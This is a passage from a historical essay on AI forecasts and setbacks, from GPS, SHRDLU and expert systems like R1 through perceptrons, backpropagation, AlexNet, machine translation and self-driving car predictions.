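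GPS's inventors had expected much more of it. Muehlhauser quotes Simon's 1957 prediction that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Simon made it in the same address in which he predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, blames some of the field's failed predictions on the belief that any problem-solving ability and knowledge would fit into the GPS scheme. He thought the goals might have been achieved if the inventors had been right about this, "but regrettably they were mistaken".

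GPS needed a person to do much of the thinking first. Someone had to describe the possible situations and actions, list the differences that mattered, rank them, and fill in a table showing which actions reduced each difference. This was manageable for a puzzle with three discs and three pegs, but not for Michie's trip to the tobacconist.

Even on puzzles, reducing the biggest difference can lead a program away from the solution. In a river-crossing puzzle, for example, somebody has to row the boat back, which temporarily leaves fewer people on the far bank. A program that allows such detours must search among them, and the number of possibilities starts to grow rapidly again. Giving the program more detailed knowledge of the problem can limit the search, but each addition makes the program less general.

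James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, reached a similar verdict in 1972, when he surveyed AI for the Science Research Council, which funded university research in Britain. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he wrote that general problem-solving programs might interest psychologists but that their performance on actual problems "has always been disappointing". Programs worked when people had built in substantial human knowledge of the particular subject. DENDRAL, for example, relied on detailed chemical knowledge to infer the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. According to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, quoted by Muehlhauser, the field turned during the 1970s from general problem solvers to expert programs of this kind.

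### SHRDLU and its blocks

Winograd took the opposite approach from GPS. He gave SHRDLU nearly complete knowledge of a very small world made up of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table.

Within that world the program was impressive. It carried out commands to stack blocks, queried impossible or ambiguous commands, and answered questions about where things were and had been. A user could define a new word, such as "steeple" for a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then ask for one.

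SHRDLU handled ambiguous sentences well because it used facts about the table while working out the grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid already on the block should go in the box, or that the pyramid should go on the block that is already in the box. The program could check whether there was a blue pyramid on a block, and if there wasn't, it tried the second reading. The translation programs that produced "maritime piglets" could not make such a check.

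Lighthill reported that some researchers who had shared his disappointment with AI became optimistic again after reading Winograd's thesis. They hoped people would soon converse with robots more generally, and some thought machine translation might revive. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who commented on Lighthill's survey, called a working model of language comprehension the "most impressive achievement of artificial intelligence to date". Most of these hopes came from Winograd's readers, and none included a date.

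The method did not carry over because it depended on a small world. SHRDLU could check any reading of a sentence against a list of everything on the table. Working out who "they" are in Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the permit takes background knowledge that no such list contains, and somebody would have to write all of it down in a form the program could use.

A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for slow conversation about the blocks, and Lighthill argued that the combinatorial explosion would make it extremely hard to extend the program to a much wider subject. He meant the growth in the number of ways a program can combine the facts it stores. There are 161,700 ways to choose three facts from 100, but about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000. Ten times as many facts therefore means about a thousand times as many combinations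 of three to consider, and the increase is larger if the program has to combine more than three.

When Danny Hillis first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, he found the field was growing explosively and wondered whether general-purpose intelligence could be far off. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the new methods did not seem to work on larger problems. "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", he recalled in a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Computers eventually became able to converse about almost anything, but through language models rather than larger versions of SHRDLU.

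### Lighthill's argument and the replies

Lighthill thought many of these disappointments arose because researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. His clearest example was theorem proving, where people in the 1950s and early 1960s had hoped that a computer could derive proofs from a set of axioms by a general procedure. Such procedures exist, but the number of possible deductions grows so quickly that it soon cancels the benefit of a faster machine. Only heuristic methods had worked. Lighthill took "heuristic" to mean relying on stored human experience of similar problems, so he counted the need for these methods as a setback for the more ambitious ideas about AI.

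McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and saw heuristics as a way to reduce it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He also thought Lighthill was wrong to attribute a chess program's skill to the formula that rates each position, because experiments had shown that the choice of which moves to examine mattered more. But McCarthy did not expect quick progress in chess. He wrote that he would lose his £250 bet with Levy if programs did not improve by 1978, and that he would not be extremely surprised to lose it.

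In his reply in the same volume, Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked leading American researchers for their opinions. He did not directly argue the point about the explosion, but he listed the field's achievements, including several ways of guiding or pruning a search. One was alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move. At best, it cuts the 10^13 sequences in the earlier example to about 6.4 million. But the number still grows exponentially, and the technique does not help a program decide what a pronoun refers to.

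McCarthy was right that Lighthill had not discovered the problem. Researchers had known about it for fifteen years, but they had not overcome it, and McCarthy agreed that the general schemes proposed so far had failed. He and Lighthill disagreed about what this implied. Lighthill thought the need to put in detailed human knowledge showed that general AI research had little to offer. McCarthy thought such knowledge was very hard to represent in a computer, and that Lighthill had missed that this was a central research problem.

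McCarthy seems to have had the stronger argument, because the combinatorial explosion explains only some of the failures. With unlimited computing power, a program could have solved any puzzle by trying every possibility. The other failures came from a lack of knowledge, which faster searching could not provide. More computing power would not have stopped the 1954 program from printing "appears" after "Vladimir", given GPS a list of the hazards on the way to the tobacconist, or given SHRDLU any knowledge of town councils.

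Lighthill's predictions were partly right. He reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and none had appeared by 2000. He also wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s computers were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques.

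One history quoted by Muehlhauser says that the British government used his report as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities. DARPA, the US military research agency, also cut its AI funding at about this time. Some histories date the start of the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low expectations, to 1973. Nilsson, however, thinks that the promise of important applications kept overall funding up, and he describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes".

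### The first-step fallacy

In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus compares it to climbing a hill and concluding that anyone who keeps going will reach the sky. Simon and Newell seem to have committed this fallacy in their ten-year predictions.

Bar-Hillel had seen the optimism about machine translation first-hand. In 1951 MIT gave him the first research post in the field, and the following year he convened its first conference. According to Hutchins, Dostert arrived at the conference as a sceptic, left convinced, and decided to carry out an experiment "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications". By 1960 Bar-Hillel was arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable because it required too much knowledge of the world.

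The fallacy concerns what early success is evidence for, so pointing it out does not show that the goal is impossible. Some early successes do lead to the goal. Dostert himself drew a comparison with the Wright brothers, whose successors built much larger aircraft using the brothers' method of three-axis control. A reasonable test is whether people got further by extending the original method or had to replace it.

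The Georgetown demonstration fails this test badly, since its sponsors dropped the method within months of getting the money to extend it. GPS is a less clear case, because it spread from one kind of problem to eleven, and later programs that plan sequences of actions still work backwards from a goal to the conditions it requires. The mistake was to assume that practical problems were like the eleven puzzles, which people had chosen partly because they were easy to state exactly. In SHRDLU's case, the fallacy was mainly committed by admirers who expected its success to extend to robots and translation, and Lighthill warned them against this within two years of the thesis.

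In 1954 it would have been hard to tell which kind of first step Dostert had taken, but someone could have found out more with little effort by giving the program Russian sentences that Garvin had not chosen, using only words already in its dictionary. Pierce drew a similar lesson in 1966, when he asked for projects costing $600,000 or $700,000 a year at each of four or five centres. He wrote that miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive", and that researchers could address the real problems only with a large enough grammar, dictionary and collection of text.

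## Why did expert systems stall after their commercial success?

DENDRAL avoided the two problems that had held back GPS and SHRDLU. A program that covers one narrow subject needs only limited knowledge, and if that knowledge is detailed enough, the program rarely has to search. Researchers called such programs expert systems, and companies spent heavily on them in the 1980s.

### How an expert system works

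An expert system has a set of if-then rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter. The interpreter finds the rules whose conditions match the facts and applies one of them. This changes the facts, so different rules may match next time. Three simplified rules for completing a computer order show how this works:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
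2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose only cabinet is full. Only rule 1 matches, so the program adds a controller. The controller has no slot, so rule 3 now matches and the program adds a cabinet. The new cabinet has a free slot, so rule 2 matches and the program installs the controller. No rule matches any more, so the program stops. It used the rules in the order 1, 3, 2, although nobody had specified that order. Other expert systems work backwards, starting from a possible conclusion, such as a diagnosis, and checking the conditions of the rules that would establish it.

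Knowledge engineers wrote the rules for expert systems after talking to specialists. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that most of these systems relied on ready-made tactics instead of reasoning from first principles, which was usually too slow for large practical problems.

### R1 at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial expert system was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Employees had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything went. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs.

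R1, which Digital renamed XCON, took over much of this work in January 1980. John McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* (1981) that a typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. A blind search would have 3^1000 possible sequences to explore, a number with 478 digits. R1 needed very little search because its rules nearly always determined the next step.

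The number of rules kept growing. The early figures below are McDermott's. The later ones come from *R1 And Beyond* (1984), by Polit, a Digital employee, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that Digital tested |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
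| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's American assembly plants |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a replacement |

A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes estimates that R1 was saving Digital $40 million a year by 1986. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million. Digital began with twelve people to maintain and develop R1, and even several times as many would probably have cost much less than either figure.

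But R1 was a poor guide to how much other expert systems would save. According to the same textbook, the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and was saving about $10 million a year, an average of only $100,000 per system.

### Getting knowledge out of experts

McDermott took about three months to write the prototype, using two manuals and conversations with a Digital engineer. It handled simple orders correctly, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, because special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

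The experts could not list everything they knew, so McDermott had to run orders through R1 and show them the results. When they spotted a mistake, they could explain what was wrong and usually remembered several related facts, which he turned into more rules. The experts swore they had told him everything about two parts of the job, so he wrote fixed procedures for those parts instead of rules. But they had left things out, and he later had to replace the procedures.

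Sometimes the missing knowledge was about the purpose of the work. A main purpose of R1 was to add missing components to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. In July 1980 a manager complained that this made R1 less useful. When a plant received an incomplete order, its staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so a plan that included unordered parts didn't help them. They had presumably known this all along, but McDermott was shocked to hear it.

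McDermott recorded these difficulties as they happened, so the evidence for them is good. R1 was still ready for regular use after less than one person-year of programming, but the difficulties meant that every new subject required another round of slow, skilled work. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes the same "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" at the telephone company AT&T, where ordering information was scattered across engineering drawings, paper guides and informal spreadsheets.

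### Cases the rules did not cover

An expert system tends to fail abruptly just outside the cases its rules cover, a weakness researchers call brittleness. If a customer orders a tape drive, none of the three example rules matches, so the program stops as if the order were complete and gives no warning that it has no rules about tape drives.

R1 had gaps like this. It originally assumed that every computer would stand in an indefinitely long room and laid out the cabinets in a straight line, so it couldn't work out exactly how long some of the cables should be. A person would have asked about the room, but R1 had no general knowledge of rooms to reveal the problem. Fixing this took a team at Carnegie Mellon about three months and 100 rules.

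Before Digital put R1 into service, six experts checked its configurations of 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, most of them in details finer than those human configurers worked out. People at Digital expected it would soon configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly. But from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes. Two were typing errors in the input and false alarms, and the other three were faults in R1's rules or its component database, so these faults affected roughly 24 per cent of orders. That is no better than the earlier 12 mistakes in 50 orders, even though engineers had been correcting R1 all year. McDermott attributed this to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders before it went into use.

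R1 survived these failures because its subject was small and an employee checked its output. Polit later described R1 as dependable. The claim that brittleness helped end the boom is a later interpretation. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists brittleness among the reasons people came to see expert systems as a failed technology, along with their lack of common sense and inability to learn. R1's history makes this interpretation plausible, but we can't tell from one company's records how much brittleness mattered elsewhere.

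### Thousands of interacting rules

In principle, a knowledge engineer can extend an expert system by adding a rule without changing the others. This worked well at first. In 1980, McDermott added two major abilities to R1 with almost no changes to its existing rules.

The difficulty is that all the rules read and change the same working memory. Suppose someone adds a fourth rule to the earlier example: if a controller has no slot, every cabinet is full and the customer's room has no space for another cabinet, choose a smaller controller. When rules 3 and 4 both match, R1's interpreter would apply rule 4 because it is more specific, as intended. But a rule that puts a power supply in the new cabinet will then no longer apply, because there is no new cabinet. Whoever writes rule 4 has to know this, even though neither rule mentions the other.

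The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. A system with 750 rules has about 281,000 pairs of rules, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, partly because McDermott grouped the rules by subtask, but a maintainer still has to find the ones that do.

When McDermott's team rewrote R1 in 1980, they eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy and simplifying. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a program convoluted, and predicted that R1 would need at least one more rewrite. Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that R1 still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change, and that Digital was rewriting it in a new language called RIME.

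About half of Digital's 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. Polit had already written that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital gave its maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. According to Wright and colleagues, Digital's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so the company split the rules into modules that people could specialise in.

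The maintenance problem is as well documented as the problem of extracting knowledge. Interactions among rules were probably one cause, and frequent changes in the subject matter were another. Some of AT&T's products changed nearly as fast as Digital's, so any program that configured them would have needed constant updates. AT&T's engineers reduced the difficulty by storing product knowledge as descriptions that their software could check for contradictions. In law, where parliaments and courts set the pace of change, *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) found that the need for updates had limited the use of expert systems.

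### The fall of the hardware market

Many AI companies wrote their programs in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold specialised computers that ran Lisp efficiently. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had far more customers and soon offered similar performance at a much lower price. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987.

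This was a failure of one product, and expert systems did not depend on it. R1 ran on Digital's ordinary computers. When it became too slow, taking about 15 minutes of processing time per order, Digital planned to replace its underlying Lisp software with software in another language. Tests suggested this would cut the time to about a minute and a half. The collapse hurt investors and made AI look like a failing industry, but cheaper computers should have made expert systems easier to sell.

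Other companies sold shells, which were tools for building expert systems. A shell contained an interpreter but no rules, so the customer still had to acquire the knowledge. Senator argues that selling shells was not a viable business because acquiring the knowledge accounted for most of the cost of an expert system. If so, the slow extraction of knowledge did more damage than the fall of the Lisp machines. Senator was writing decades later, but the explanation fits what McDermott and Polit recorded at the time.

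Expert systems remained in use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, nearly all in papers from 1986 or later. Companies are more likely to publicise successes, so this count is a poor guide to the failure rate. Software makers also built rule processing into databases and other ordinary products, where people stopped thinking of it as AI. The approach stalled in the sense that adding rules did not lead to much more general or capable systems.

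### The Fifth Generation and Cyc

Two projects of the 1980s were more ambitious. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would carry out logical inference on many processors in parallel, draw on large stores of knowledge, and talk with people in ordinary language. The plan alarmed other governments. Britain restored the AI funding it had cut after Lighthill's report, and American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

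By 1992 the Japanese engineers had met some of their goals, building working parallel machines with a programming language and an operating system. They had not built a computer that could converse freely or reason across many subjects, the goals that had made the project famous. Industry showed little interest in the machines. Like the Lisp machines, they also had to compete with ordinary computers that improved every year.

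In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project at MCC. He thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, the background knowledge that nobody bothers to write down, such as that people who die stay dead. He planned to have a staff write this knowledge by hand in a logical language, so that many different programs could use it. SHRDLU would have needed this kind of knowledge to understand the sentence about the councilmen and the permit.

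In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to acquire most of the rest by reading. By its fourth decade it contained roughly 25 million rules and other assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. The two totals may not be strictly comparable, but the estimate was clearly far too low, and Cyc never reached the point where reading could replace most of the hand-coding.

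Cyc found some specialised uses. Lenat's company, Cycorp, used it to search patient records for medical research and to organise information about terrorist groups for the American government. But it did not become the common foundation for other AI programs that Lenat had planned. Language models later acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, though Senator points out that this knowledge is uncurated and may be inaccurate.

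### The warnings of 1984

Some AI researchers expected trouble while the boom was still growing. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that a fad might create "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, as had happened before. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces a 1984 conference panel discussion about whether expectations had risen too high.

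Drew McDermott of Yale moderated the panel, which also included John McDermott, who built R1. Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, the American military's AI programme collapsed, the Fifth Generation went nowhere, every start-up failed and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He added that he thought neither this nor a milder version was very likely, though people often cite the worst case as a prediction.

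Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more pessimistic. He said that large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had little training in AI. He expected these groups to disappoint their companies, whose presidents would then complain to senior Defense Department officials, putting research funding at risk. He also admitted that when a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now thought that fifty might not be enough.

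Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and expert systems "in the not too distant future". This was the most accurate forecast on the panel, and the Lisp machine market collapsed three years later. But he also thought government funding would hold steady or rise. Senator writes that research funding fell significantly along with commercial investment. A history column in Communications of the ACM describes a government-funded bubble that burst and started a two-decade slump.

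John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead people to withdraw their support. He thought customers who expected too much would simply become better informed, as long as some systems were useful. When an audience member asked for successful examples other than R1, he named several, admitted that he didn't know how much money they saved, and predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years. The list did grow, and Digital alone had 40 expert systems by 1988, but he was too optimistic about support. Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that by 1993 the euphoria had gone and researchers were still worried about an AI winter.

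The panel shows that informed people could see the risk of a slump, and that Schank and Ohlander understood some of the ways it might happen. But the panellists disagreed, and the moderator who made the term "AI winter" famous thought one was unlikely, so the panel is not evidence that researchers in general predicted the slump.

### What the boom had promised

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful products rather than human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three published predictions from 1971 to 1992 of human-level AI or something like it. Two were by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

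Three is a small number, but Muehlhauser warns that the collection contains mostly forecasts that were easy to find. Some people also expected more than narrow products. Schank told the panel about a property developer who believed that expert systems could already model everything a person knew. The Fifth Generation and Cyc projects both aimed for broad abilities, though not necessarily the full range of human intellectual work.

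Even so, Muehlhauser's reading fits most of the evidence. Companies bought expert systems to configure computers or diagnose faults, and *Fortune* predicted in 1984 that programs able to outperform human experts would be rare and very specialised. The boom's main claim about what AI could do was that hand-written rules could do many specialised jobs profitably. R1 showed this for at least one job, but the low average savings at DuPont suggest that few others were as lucrative. Hardly anyone had predicted that expert systems would lead to human-level AI by a particular date, so their decline should not count as another failed forecast like Simon's and Minsky's.

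## Which approaches were written off or stalled and later worked?

While companies were buying expert systems in the 1980s, a few researchers were reviving neural networks, which most of the field had abandoned more than a decade earlier. Neural networks now underlie nearly all leading AI systems, so this is the clearest case of AI researchers writing off an approach too soon. Machine translation and self-driving cars also disappointed people for years before they worked, but for different reasons.

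### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in 1957. An image fell on a grid of light sensors, and a layer of fixed detectors responded to patterns in small groups of them. An output unit fired if the weighted total of the detectors' signals exceeded a threshold. A training rule raised the weights of the active detectors if the unit failed to fire when it should have, and lowered them if it fired when it shouldn't have. Mathematicians soon proved that if any set of weights could classify all the training examples correctly, this rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

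In July 1958 the US Navy, which was funding the work, showed reporters a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704. After about fifty trials it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The article also said that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech, and that the first full machine, able to read and write, would take about a year to build and cost $100,000.

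Rosenblatt built a machine, the Mark I, which had 400 light sensors and learned to recognise letters and simple shapes. It could not read or write in any ordinary sense, so the forecast with a deadline failed. The predictions about faces and speech, which had no deadline, came true about half a century later through neural networks.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these machines could compute, in 1969. The simplest example of a limit is "exclusive or", or XOR. A unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. The unit fires when its weighted total is greater than *t*, which gives four conditions:

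| First input | Second input | Should it fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | No | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold works, however long anyone trains the unit.

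Minsky and Papert's theorems covered a more powerful kind of perceptron, one with detectors. XOR is the two-input case of parity, the problem of telling whether the number of active inputs is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can solve parity only if at least one of its detectors takes input from every point in the image, and that telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires detectors that take input from more and more points as the image grows. A perceptron whose detectors each take input from only a few points therefore cannot do either task on large images.

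These results still hold, but they don't apply to networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Such a network can compute XOR with three units. The first fires if at least one input is 1, the second fires only if both are, and the output unit fires if the first does and the second doesn't. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units could compute any logical function, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the inner layers.

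Minsky and Papert also discussed networks with many layers. They saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to these networks, and their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension was sterile. They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and they allowed that somebody might find a powerful new convergence theorem. Many readers came away thinking that Minsky and Papert had proved this judgment as well as their result about the perceptron.

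### Did the book cause the decline?

Before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969, several groups had already left neural networks for other work because they could not train networks with more than one layer. Rosenblatt and his colleagues knew by then that single-layer machines were limited, and Minsky and Papert's criticisms had been circulating for years. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) he disputed the usual story that the book killed research on neural networks until the 1980s. He argues that the book mattered largely because of how people used it. Supporters of symbolic AI were competing for the same money and researchers, and the book gave them a respectable reason to treat the question as closed.

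Minsky and Papert similarly wrote in the 1988 edition that progress had already nearly stopped for lack of adequate theory. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Olazaran's interviews support them on this point. Some research continued. In 1979, Kunihiko Fukushima published a network that could recognise handwritten digits wherever they appeared in an image. The book probably deepened and prolonged an existing decline, but it's hard to say by how much, since nobody knows what funders would have done without it.

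### Backpropagation

Rosenblatt's rule relies on knowing what the output unit should have done. For a unit in an inner layer this is unknown, so it is unclear how to correct its weights. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that Rosenblatt wrote of "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 but did not know how to implement it.

One obstacle was the threshold that made each unit either on or off. Slightly changing a weight usually doesn't change such a unit's output, so it doesn't show which direction would help. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve solves this. Suppose the network's output is too low, an inner unit connects to the output unit with a weight of 3, and the output unit's curve has a slope of 0.1 at that point. Raising the inner unit's signal by 0.01 would raise the output by about 0.01 × 3 × 0.1, or 0.003. The training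 procedure therefore changes the weights leading into the inner unit to raise its signal, then repeats the calculation for each earlier layer, back to the input.

Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to find which way to adjust every weight to reduce the network's error, all in a single backward pass. Several people worked it out independently from about 1970. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 by showing that inner units trained this way developed useful features that nobody had designed.

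Minsky and Papert were right that the learning theorem would not carry over to multilayer networks. Backpropagation can get stuck and does not guarantee a correct set of weights even when one exists, but it turned out to work well anyway. In 1988 they still doubted that its successes on small problems would extend to large ones. This was a sensible worry, because SHRDLU and the General Problem Solver had failed to extend in that way, and for about twenty years it seemed fairly well founded. Networks read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, but those with many layers were hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies the correction by a slope at each layer as it works backwards. If each slope is 0.25, the largest possible for the commonly used sigmoid curve, ten layers shrink the correction to about a millionth of its size unless large weights make up for it. Many researchers moved to other statistical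 methods, and neural networks went out of fashion again.

### Data, computing power and the 2012 result

In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs labelled by online workers. In an annual competition, programs trained on 1.2 million of these photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per image, and the result counted as an error if none was right.

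In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a neural network later called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best competing entry. AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million adjustable weights, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games. Each chip could do more than 100 million times as many calculations a second as the IBM 704 that ran the 1958 demonstration. Most of AlexNet's units used a function whose slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, which reduced the shrinking of corrections as they passed back through the layers.

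The basic method was backpropagation through layers of simple units, as in 1986, and the early layers scanned the image in a way that went back to Fukushima. Some techniques were new, but most of the difference came from data and computing power. Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. Leon Dostert had made the same kind of claim about his Russian translation program in 1954, but Krizhevsky and colleagues turned out to be right. By 2015 the winning network had 152 layers and an error rate below 4 per cent.

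Neural networks were premature in 1958, but the approach was sound. Results alone gave little reason to think so in 1975, or even in 2005. The theorem could not settle the question because it concerned a different machine, and nobody yet had the data or the computers to test a large network on a million images.

### Machine translation changed its method twice

Machine translation researchers kept their goal but eventually replaced their original approach. After ALPAC's 1966 report, they went on writing translation rules by hand for more than twenty years, with modest success. In the late 1980s, Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and colleagues at IBM instead used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, to have a computer estimate how often each word or phrase in one language corresponds to one in the other.

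To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* that maximised P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*), where P(*e*) is the probability that someone would write *e* at all and P(*f* | *e*) is the probability of *f* given *e*. One of ALPAC's sample programs had printed "onion/bow", but a statistical program can choose between the two words without a rule about onions, because "chop the onion" is much more common in English text than "chop the bow".

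Warren Weaver suggested using statistics for translation in 1949, but this approach was also written off. A referee of the IBM group's 1988 conference paper wrote that everyone had recognised Weaver's idea as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." By 2006 Google was offering the public a statistical translation service.

Statistical programs translated short phrases and joined them, so they often missed connections between distant words in long sentences. From 2014 researchers trained neural networks to read a whole sentence and then produce the translation word by word. Google began switching to such a network in 2016 and reported that it made 60 per cent fewer errors on average than the older system. The test used isolated, simple sentences, as in the 1954 demonstration, but Google also put the network into a public service where people could enter any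 text. In 2017 Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation.

Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to show how much knowledge translation needs. He argued that no imaginable program could tell from the sizes of boxes and pens that this "pen" is a child's playpen. He was right that nobody would write all such knowledge down, but he did not foresee that a program could acquire it from text. Language models now handle such sentences easily. Hand-written rules failed at translation even with more rules and faster computers, but their failure was poor evidence about whether machines could translate well.

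### Doubts and promises about self-driving cars

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. They wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to interpret so many sights and sounds that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the driver's behaviour. In March of that year, the best of the fifteen vehicles that started DARPA's 142-mile driverless race across the Mojave Desert covered just over seven miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional human control.

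Levy and Murnane's argument, often cited as an embarrassing failure, was mainly about rules. It resembles John McDermott's finding, from questioning Digital's engineers, that people cannot state everything they know how to do. Nobody has written a complete set of rules for a left turn. Engineers got around the problem by training neural networks on large amounts of driving data and combining them with maps, laser sensors and some hand-written software. Levy and Murnane correctly saw the limits of writing rules but mistook them for limits on computers.

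Carmakers erred in the other direction by promising self-driving cars too early. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) cites the historian Peter Norton on General Motors, which promised at the 1939 World's Fair that autonomous vehicles would arrive by 1960, and promised them again at the 1964 fair. In 2017 Brooks collected 23 predictions by industry leaders from a website about driverless cars. By the end of 2021, the dates for 17 of them had passed, including Audi's promise of full autonomy by 2017. He judged that none of the 17 had come true or come close.

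Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in April 2019 that the company would have a million autonomous taxis on the road by the end of 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee jokingly agreed to eat all of them, but by the deadline there were none. Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* quotes a May 2019 article that describes the forecast as a million cars with self-driving hardware. That is a much weaker claim, since a car can have the hardware for years without being able to drive itself.

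By January 2026, Brooks counted 18 of the 20 predictions as overdue and still none as fulfilled. This verdict is a little harsh because it depends on a strict definition of self-driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began carrying a few passengers without a driver in Chandler, Arizona, in 2019. But the executives had generally promised cars that people could buy or hail almost anywhere, and those did not arrive on time.

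### Driverless taxis in 2026

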